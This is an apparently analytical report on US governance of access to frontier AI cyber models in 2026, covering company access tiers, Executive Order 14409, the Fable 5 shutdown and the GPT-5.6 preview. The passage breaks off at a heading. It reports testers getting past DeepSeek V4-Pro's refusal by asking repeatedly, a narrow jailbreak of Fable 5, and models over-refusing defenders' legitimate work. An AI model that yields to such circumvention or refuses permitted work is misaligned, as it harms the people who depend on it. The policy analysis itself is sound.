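# Who should decide access to frontier AI capabilities in the United States, and through what institutions

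## What is being decided when access to a frontier AI model is limited?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build most of the leading ones. Until 2026, these companies decided more or less alone who could use their models, when, and on what terms. Then the White House intervened through a voluntary program, an export control order and informal requests. No federal statute assigns the decision to anyone, and people now disagree about who should make it.

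The term "frontier" describes a moving benchmark, as the Center for American Progress notes in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A model can drop out of the category just because a better one appears. This makes the term awkward to use in a rule, which has to pick out particular models on a particular day. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, in the Federal Register) therefore uses a narrower category, the "covered frontier model", for models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify through a classified process, so outsiders cannot work out from public documents what the threshold is.

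### One capability, two uses

Software vulnerabilities set off the 2026 dispute. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do things its makers never intended, such as crashing a server or taking it over. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the mistake, and a patch is a change to the program that fixes it.

In April 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described how researchers at Anthropic had tested the new model. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where it might fail, and ran the program to check. When it found a flaw, it wrote a report with steps for reproducing it and a demonstration exploit. The program's maintainer needs this report to write a patch, but an attacker needs the same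 report to break in, and either could have typed the same request.

The jump in ability was large. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts; Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked for exploits in the evening and had working ones by morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for any of this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and those gains improved its patching too. If that is right, a developer can't easily leave out the dangerous half and keep the rest. (Anthropic sells the model, but the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that runs its own tests, also counts Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen.)

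In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported that a single run of the company's system had confirmed 948 vulnerabilities in Linux and generated patches for them for $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 each. The same month, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, could turn Firefox fixes into working attacks before the fixes reached users, for about $1,000 per exploit. The two prices aren't directly comparable, because finding unknown flaws is harder than working backwards from a published fix, but cost isn't much of a barrier for either defenders or attackers.

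If both sides can use the capability, a lot depends on who gets it first. A flaw is nearly worthless to attackers if a company patches it before they find it. This is the case for giving defenders a head start. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) tested it on Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave a small group of large US firms early access to Mythos Preview. Mosk compared those firms with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from its models. Firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed and took no longer to fix reported flaws. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from a base of 1.4%.

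The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell, but the number did not change. If a firm discloses more than twice as many flaws and attackers exploit as many as before, the share falls by more than half even if no attack was prevented. So the study is good evidence that publishing many extra flaws did not help attackers, but weaker evidence that early access prevented attacks. Mosk also could not observe whether users installed the patches, and Anthropic had chosen the firms.

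The head start also hurt independent researchers, who earn bounties by reporting flaws to software companies and did not get the model. Those who had worked only on code from the firms with early access reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and switched to other companies' software.

### The decisions inside "access"

Limiting access to a frontier AI model involves more than a yes-or-no decision about release. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) offers three useful terms for describing the options. *Model aspects* are the things a developer could share: the code, the training data, the outputs, and the weights, which are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. An *access style* is a way of using one of those aspects under given permissions. An *access group* is a set of people with similar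 needs or permissions, such as a company's own staff, government testers, outside auditors or the public. Governing access therefore means deciding which groups get which styles of access to which aspects, and under what circumstances.

Four types of access come up often. With a chat interface, a user types messages and reads the replies. With a programming interface (API), the user's own software sends requests to the model, possibly thousands at a time. With fine-tuning, the user trains the model further on chosen examples, which changes its behavior and may weaken its safeguards. With downloadable weights, the user holds a copy of the model and can run or modify it without the developer's knowledge. Such a model is called *open-weight*.

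A developer can mix these forms of access, and it then makes little sense to ask whether the model is "released". *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) gives the example of a company that hands the weights to a government safety institute, lets trusted researchers fine-tune through an API, and offers the public a chat window. It calls the whole arrangement an access regime.

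In practice an access decision bundles at least six choices:

1. **Whether** to release the model at all. Anthropic said at the launch of Mythos Preview that it would not make that model generally available.
2. **When.** In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).
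3. **To whom first.** Under Executive Order 14409, developers can let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they give it to other "trusted partners", meaning organizations that may use it ahead of the public.
4. **In what form**, from chat to weights.
5. **With which safeguards.** Anthropic's public model Fable 5 was essentially Mythos with guardrails added, in the description of HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), a law firm's note.
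6. **Who may withdraw it**, and for what reasons.

People can agree on one of these and disagree about another. Different groups also want early access for unrelated purposes. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, distinguishes governments that want to see what a model can do, independent evaluators who test whether it is safe, and defenders who want to fix their own systems. Giving one group access doesn't help the others. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), evaluators often get only limited access, which makes their tests less rigorous. Companies still cite those tests as evidence that a model is safe to deploy.

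Permission to use a model also does not guarantee the ability to use it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, add three practical conditions: resources, technical usability and usefulness for the task. A rural hospital with permission to use a vulnerability-finding model would get little benefit from it if nobody on staff could act on the results.

The six choices are the same whoever makes them, but most of this research assumed that the developer does. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes this assumption in the best-known earlier proposals and suggests that regulators should run the tiers instead.

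### What can be undone

While a model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can watch for misuse, ban users, tighten safeguards or switch the model off. June 2026 provided a demonstration. On June 12 the Commerce Department required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by disabling both for every customer. Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30, according to Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Customers lost 18 days of use, but the decision itself was reversible. (Not everything about hosted access is. If someone had used the models to write an exploit in the meantime, switching them off would not have erased it.)

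Weights are different because they are a file that people can copy. Once they are public, the developer cannot find and delete every copy. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists what the developer permanently loses: the ability to monitor use, ban users, improve safeguards later, and withdraw the model. The main safeguard left is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo it easily. When the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, the institute's testers got past the refusal just by asking again a few times.

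Open weights are attractive largely because of this same permanence. A business that holds its own copy can keep its data in-house and adapt the model, and no provider or government can suddenly cut off its access. The June cutoff made that risk concrete. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), senators complained that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" was pushing the market toward open-weight models from China.

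A developer can end a mistaken delay at any time but can't reverse a mistaken release of weights. Kembery and Reed conclude that companies should take particular care with irreversible forms of access. That seems right, but it doesn't settle how long to wait, because waiting also does harm. Kembery and colleagues list safety research that happens too late, useful applications that nobody builds, and power concentrated among those who do have access.

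Restrictions also lose their effect over time. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in cyber capability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It warned that this did not predict how soon open models would match the more recent leap by Mythos Preview. If the gap stays about that size, keeping a US model closed gives defenders months to prepare but little else. A proposed release of weights should then be judged by what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls marginal risk (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), which is the danger the release adds to what existing models already make possible.

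### Who does what in US law

Congress could pass a statute that creates a body to make access decisions, sets the criteria, funds the work, and overrides state laws on the same subject (preemption). The president can veto a bill, and in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects that threat to shape any AI law the new Congress passes.

The executive branch carries out statutes and uses the powers Congress has delegated to it. One is the power to impose export controls, which require permission to send listed goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign nationals. A president can direct federal agencies by executive order but cannot use an order to create a licensing power that no law provides. Under section 3(c) of Executive Order 14409, nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

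When somebody sues, courts can block a government action that violates a statute or the Constitution, but they don't set release dates. The Congressional Research Service recounts that in March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, in one of two lawsuits the company had brought. States can pass their own laws on AI companies, as long as those laws are constitutional and federal law doesn't displace them.

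None of this assigns the decision to anyone. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described a federal approach that relies largely on voluntary testing and existing powers, and raised mandatory pre-release testing as an option for Congress. A Senate draft bill that appeared in September would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. On December 2, Arnold and Amdur (2026), in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, were still urging Congress to act. Until it does, the developer decides by default, because a business is generally free to choose its customers.

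### Expertise, authority and legitimacy

Arguments about who should decide tend to conflate three questions: who can judge the risk, who has the legal power to act on that judgment, and whose decision the people affected would have good reason to accept.

Developers start well ahead on expertise because they see a model first and know how they built it. But *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) argues that knowing a model best does not settle who should have final say. Wang is concerned with businesses that let AI systems take consequential actions, where a developer with final say would hold "authority without consequence"; Wang still favors strong upstream control over access to dangerous frontier capabilities. Developers' expertise also has gaps. Judging the danger of a hacking model requires knowing how fast hospitals and banks install patches, and a lab has no special insight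 into that. Kembery and Reed (2024) found that companies' access decisions were often ad hoc and based on little evidence, and noted that the access regime that brings in the most customers may also help malicious users.

The legal power to stop a model's release is separate from the expertise needed to evaluate the model, and an agency or official may have one without the other. In August 2026 a group of senators asked the administration which legal authorities it was relying on to restrict access to models, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026). Identifying those authorities would not establish whether the restrictions were wise.

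Legitimacy is the hardest of the three to define. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. Even if the administration's technical testing were flawless and no statute forbade the choice, most people would still object to the secrecy and favoritism. RUSI asks for a known decision-maker, published criteria, and some recourse for those denied access, all of which are missing in such a case. It contrasts the US order's classified threshold with the EU's AI Act, a published statute that gives the regulator power to demand information and evaluate models.

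The same objection applies to companies. Anthropic chose Glasswing's first members itself. It knew the model better than anyone and was free to pick its partners, but the independent researchers it left out had no public body to appeal to.

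## How have AI companies chosen who gets their strongest models?

During the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI themselves picked the early users of their best hacking models. Anthropic began with a short list of organizations it had chosen, while OpenAI took applications and checked who the applicants were. By October the two programs looked much more alike.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (April 7, 2026), names eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the chipmakers Broadcom and NVIDIA, the networking and security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received the model, Mythos Preview. Members could use it to search their own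 and open-source code for flaws, examine compiled programs without seeing the source code, and run penetration tests (authorized break-ins). Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which members would pay.

The statement gave no criteria for admission. It invited maintainers of open-source software to apply but provided no application form for organizations such as hospital chains or small security firms. Organizations instead lobbied Anthropic for two months, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

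On June 2 Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) comes closest to stating a criterion. It says that a successful attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic, and estimates that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing members by how many people an attack could affect makes sense if the aim is to fix the most widely used code first, but it does little for a county hospital running old software that nobody else uses.

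In the same post, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. One week later it released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 blocked some high-risk security and biology requests and passed them to an older model, and Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that this would affect some legitimate work too. Anthropic had settled for blunt safeguards instead of the precise ones it had described. That may well have been the right decision, but an outsider could hardly have predicted it from the June 2 post.

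In August, Anthropic found a way to share the model's findings without sharing the model. Customers of Claude Security, its code-scanning product, now receive what Mythos 5 finds but can't prompt it directly, as described in The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). (By then the government had to approve the names on both companies' partner lists, as Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported in July.)

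On October 6, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a larger Cyber Verification Program with three tiers and published entry requirements. Glasswing members move to the top tier, which newcomers can reach only after an in-depth review by Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic chose the Glasswing members in the spring without a published test, and that choice still affects who has the widest permissions.

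### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI had started earlier, in February. An attacker and a defender can type the same request, so OpenAI decided to consider who was making it, as its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains. Individual applicants go through a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) cites a source who said that even federal agencies went through the same vetting as commercial customers.

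A week after Glasswing's launch, OpenAI announced it was expanding its trusted access program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company promised "clear, objective criteria" and said it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Given the timing, this reads as implicit criticism of Anthropic.

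OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of what the different levels of access allowed in May. When a user asked for an exploit for a published flaw, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on, but refused to run the exploit against a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group, built the tool for doing so.

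The access program is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's suite of security products, and since August it has had two tiers called Blue and Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test in which models were given advanced offensive requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removes safeguards that get in the way of routine defensive work, but for anything resembling an attack, its "trusted" users are in nearly the same position as the public.

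OpenAI had approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces for access by September, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The company also committed $1 billion in subsidized access, giving priority to water systems, electric grid operators, local governments, community banks and others with small security budgets.

The current tiers at the two companies line up closely:

| Tier | Who may apply | Main uses |
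|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a reported flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations only, up to 75 users | Authorized break-ins, exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations only, up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids |
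| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | Code review, malware analysis, incident response |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations only | Advanced security tests, controlled vulnerability research |

The companies' vetting differs more than their access tiers do. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists documents that an outsider could check. For example, a security-testing firm can support its application with a recognized accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw, though neither guarantees approval. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an outside service may first verify that a business is real, and OpenAI then runs internal "suitability" checks. One factor OpenAI weighs is the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem. Two honest reviewers could easily disagree about that for almost any applicant, so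 it is hard to reconcile with the April promise of objective criteria.

### Responsible Access Policies

In 2024, Kembery and Reed proposed that each AI developer add a Responsible Access Policy to its safety framework, the document that explains how it handles dangerous capabilities. The policy would cover how the company tests a model under each style of access and how it judges the risk from each kind of user. It would also commit the company in advance to conditions for granting or revoking access. Businesses and governments that depend on a model could then plan around the policy, and critics could contest it. At the time, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as one.

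By late 2026 much of this existed. OpenAI tested models under different styles of access, but the completion rates it reported measure how often a model complies, not how much damage a dishonest user could do with the answers. Both companies sort users by risk and ask for more evidence at higher tiers.

Advance commitments are still mostly missing, and the published program rules name no test result or event that would lead either company to open a tier to more people or close it to everyone. The access procedures are also largely separate from the companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic keeps its entry requirements in a help-center article. In August, OpenAI used its Preparedness Framework to rate GPT-5.6-Cyber "High" for cyber capability, short of "Critical", but the Daybreak rules governed who could use it. Capability ratings do affect timing, though. Days earlier, OpenAI had delayed another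 model, Astra, after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

Kembery and Reed worried that poorly implemented company access policies would reduce support for legislation without making access more responsible. Detailed application forms could have that effect, because they make a program seem governed by rules even where the important decisions, such as when to release Fable 5, follow no published rule.

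### Should developers keep the choice?

The usual argument for letting developers decide who gets access begins with their lead in expertise, which also lets them correct their own mistakes quickly. OpenAI's experience supports this. Security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber refused too much, and on OpenAI's test it completed only 57.3% of advanced requests. Its successor completed 95.0% and came three months after the first preview. It's hard to imagine an outside agency diagnosing and fixing that problem as fast.

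But neither company could tell from knowing its model who needed access most. Anthropic acknowledged in June that its first cohort had underrepresented power, water and healthcare. OpenAI announced its large commitment to utilities in September, after attacks on US water systems.

Companies can act quickly because they can give away their own products without asking anyone. Many Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public heard of it. OpenAI wanted defenders to use up its $1 billion within six months, whereas a federal agency would have needed Congress to appropriate the money. Even so, the programs grew slowly compared with the need. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, when Glasswing had room for about 200. In the fall, high demand was pushing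 its reviews for Red Team Access past their two-week target.

The argument that developers should decide who gets access because they pay for mistakes is weaker than it first appears. A victim might sue the developer if a vetted customer uses its model in an attack, but a hospital that is refused access and later hacked by criminals will struggle to hold the developer responsible. A company worried about lawsuits therefore has reason to refuse doubtful cases, even when refusing does more harm overall. The high refusal rates that defenders reported to Axios fit this account, though safeguards that can't tell attackers from defenders would produce the same complaints.

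Critics of company discretion worry most about commercial motives. Axios pointed out that restricted access lets Anthropic and OpenAI keep hacking tools from criminals while still selling them, at a time when both companies are considering going public. The evidence is mixed. Google builds competing models but was still a launch partner in Anthropic's Glasswing, so Anthropic did not exclude all its rivals. OpenAI states that a purchase does not guarantee access.

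On the other hand, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks are Glasswing launch partners and are also listed as security partners in OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026). Smaller security companies had to compete with firms that had early access to both companies' models. Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, because it sells a security product, Claude Security, and decides whether companies that may compete with it can build products on its restricted models. A security firm needs Anthropic's approval for each product, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. That rule is defensible on safety grounds, and Claude Security also gave its users only the model's findings.

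The complaint that the programs shut out researchers was largely right about Glasswing's early months, judging by Mosk's figures on bounty hunters. It is less true now, because independent researchers can apply to Anthropic for Defense Access with a government ID, and the company aims to answer within two days. Both companies still close their upper tiers to individual applicants, although OpenAI has made some exceptions.

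The duty to give reasons has changed very little. Applicants rejected from Anthropic's program can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence, but Anthropic does not promise an explanation in its rules for rejected applicants. If Anthropic sees activity that violates its policies, it may narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion". OpenAI says only that approval is not automatic.

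The record best supports developer discretion in the first weeks after a discovery, when nobody else knows what the model can do and waiting for a public process would delay defenders. The case weakens as a program grows. By October the companies were checking business registrations, certificates and passports, which a public agency could do without special knowledge of the model.

### What the companies ask of government

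Neither company now asks for complete discretion, though their proposals differ a lot in how much they would give up.

OpenAI's blueprint *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) argues that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. It calls on Congress to give permanent legal status and funding to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers would have to submit the most capable models to it for evaluation before public release. CAISI would test each model and its safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them. A federal law would also override state laws on the same risks.

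OpenAI would thus give up the freedom to release a top model untested or keep the government's findings private, but it would still decide whether and when to release a model, and who gets it first. Publicity would put pressure on developers, since any that ignored CAISI's advice would have to do so openly. That pressure could matter a lot, but only if CAISI finishes its work. Under the blueprint, a developer could release without penalty if CAISI missed a statutory deadline, even if the cause was a lack of staff or hardware. Congress would therefore in effect abolish the requirement if it underfunded the office.

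On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Otherwise, the developer would decide whether to release it. The government would therefore bear the burden of proof, even though it usually knows less about the model than the developer does. The standard may also suit hacking models poorly, because their danger is often spread over thousands of possible break-ins, none of which has to be imminent or catastrophic on its own.

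The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates called Anthropic's draft bill weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft did not require model evaluators to be licensed, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

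In November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to propose giving the government considerably more control. His outline for legislation includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the labs, and a government power to block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government would then have a say in what companies train and how they use their models internally, well before they offer them to customers. Amodei opposes a general pause, so developers that met these conditions would continue building and releasing models.

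Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies were shaping the rules to suit themselves. The criticism has some merit when applied to the assessments and resident evaluators, because their cost would burden a small developer more than Anthropic. It fits the waiting period less well, because the companies with the strongest models would have to wait first.

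## How did the White House come to control access in 2026?

On May 21, 2026, President Trump cancelled an Oval Office event with technology executives where he had planned to sign an executive order on frontier AI. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Newsday. By the end of June, his administration had forced one company to switch off its best models and asked another to hold back a launch.

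### The order of June 2

Trump's advisers disagreed about how far the government should go. Politico described three camps, according to a summary by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models like Claude Mythos because foreign adversaries might use them as weapons. David Sacks favored a pro-innovation approach. Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look. Tom's Hardware reported that an early draft of the order would have made vetting mandatory. The order Trump signed was instead close to what Wiles and Bessent had wanted.

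Senior aides persuaded Trump that he couldn't put off a framework indefinitely, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. He approved a revised text on the night of June 1 and signed it the next day without a ceremony. The main change was a shorter review period, with companies asked for access 30 days ahead instead of the 90 in the May draft. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) noted that Politico called the cut the AI industry's "latest victory". Pompilio (2026) wrote in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the signed text was otherwise nearly identical to the draft Politico had published on May 22.

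Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days, until August 1, to set up a review procedure. In the text printed in the Federal Register, the procedure has four steps:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and they set the threshold for a covered frontier model. They share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".
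2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building passes the threshold. The NSA Director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.
3. If the model passes, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government has to protect the developer's trade secrets and keep the model secure.
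4. The developer and the government work together to choose those trusted partners, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

No one approves a public release in any of the four steps. The agencies must build the benchmark, but developers "would be able to" take part in the other steps, and the order sets no penalty for declining. Section 3(c) also disclaims any licensing requirement.

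The order's 30 days run before release to the other trusted partners, though press reports often described them as a period before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days even if everyone followed the order.

The disclaimer in section 3(c) also limits only what section 3 authorizes. Section 5 preserves every power that agencies already hold under other laws, so the order did not promise that the government would never block a model.

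The partner clause drew early criticism. Juan Londono of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in remarks quoted by Tom's Hardware that such moves could make weaponization possible. The government also had its own interest in early access. On June 5, Trump signed a national security memorandum directing officials to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. The officials choosing who gets a model early would therefore work for a government that is itself a customer.

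The order gave no named role to CAISI, the civilian office with the most obvious expertise in testing models. Its parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is only consulted. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that a Commerce Department spokesperson declined to answer questions about the omission. The order also provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the benchmarking would have.

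### The shutdown of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The administration's first big intervention didn't use this procedure. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, it received a letter that cited national security authorities and ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. An unnamed US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

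Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. To block only some users, it would have had to determine every user's citizenship on a Friday evening, and Fable 5 had, by its own count, hundreds of millions of customers.

The letter gave no specific reason. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company believed someone had shown the government a jailbreak, or a way around the safeguards, for Fable 5. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found a small number of minor, known vulnerabilities. It also found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could discover the same flaws without a jailbreak.

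If Anthropic was right, cutting off Fable 5 reduced the danger very little, since an attacker could have switched to a competitor's model the same evening. But this account of the government's reasons comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem look small. Officials may have had evidence they didn't share.

Anthropic's more general objection doesn't depend on that evidence. The company distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock some harmful help in specific circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of it. No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow ones. If one narrow jailbreak is enough to recall a model, no developer can safely release anything. A government could reasonably reply that a more capable model needs a stricter standard, but it would then have to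 specify that standard.

In the weeks before launch, Anthropic had worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers for thousands of hours in total to attack Fable 5's safeguards. This was close to what the June 2 order asked of developers, but it didn't protect Anthropic. The company didn't object to the government having a power to block models, but asked for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

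On June 26 the government let more than 100 organizations resume use, four days before Commerce lifted the restrictions altogether.

The shutdown may have done more lasting damage abroad. The administration wanted other countries to build on American AI. Kerry (2026) argued in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* that the cutoff undercut this goal when other governments were already trying to depend less on US technology. Insurance Journal (2026) quoted Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, as saying that the models were becoming "strategic assets" with tightly controlled access.

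### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still offline. On June 24 Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff that the company would start with a small group of partners because the federal government had asked it to, The Information reported. The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. (Anthropic's cutoff had come after release.)

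The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies, and accounts differ on the government's role in choosing them. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had "shared" their participation with the government. The choice remained with OpenAI if it only shared the list, but not if the government approved it.

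OpenAI's announcement also attributed the phased release to the jump in capabilities and to uncertainty, because tests can't capture every possible use. The company wrote that Sol, the strongest version, had found bugs and some building blocks of exploits in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, but had not built a complete working attack on its own. Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. But in a tweet that the Center for American Progress quotes, Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch. That is hard to reconcile with a phased release based on the company's own safety judgment, unless the government's request changed the plan.

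Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI described its situation as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. OpenAI complied but objected publicly that this kind of process shouldn't become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users. It said it complied because this was the quickest way to a broad release. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch, 12 days after the preview began.

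Even some people who wanted the government involved disliked case-by-case decisions. Investors and executives interviewed for Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) asked for rules instead. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said it was hard to build "when there's a moving target". Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI startup, warned that developers might game any benchmark the rules relied on. A classified benchmark is harder to game, but it also makes it harder for developers to know what standard they have to meet.

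### Gold Eagle

In section 2(d) of the June order, Trump also directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with industry. Its job was to coordinate the search for software flaws so that participants didn't interfere with each other, to confirm the flaws they found, and to decide which patches to release first. The Congressional Research Service observed that Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The clearinghouse started in July under the name Gold Eagle.

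On July 17 CNBC reported that the administration was using Gold Eagle for another purpose, deciding which companies could use the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Retellings of the story differ on how far this had gone. Constantin, citing two people familiar with the matter, wrote that the administration was already dictating access. Quartz (2026) wrote that the White House was "moving to" take control, and that the program would create a central body with authority to decide which partners got new models. The White House denied that it approved releases and called participation "voluntary".

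Section 2(d) gives the clearinghouse no role in deciding who gets a model. Linking access decisions to its work coordinating the search for flaws is sensible, since a coordinator needs to know who has the best tools for finding them, but that is very different from choosing who may have those tools. In the order, only the fourth step of section 3, where the government and the developer pick partners together, fits the reported role.

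### The framework nobody published

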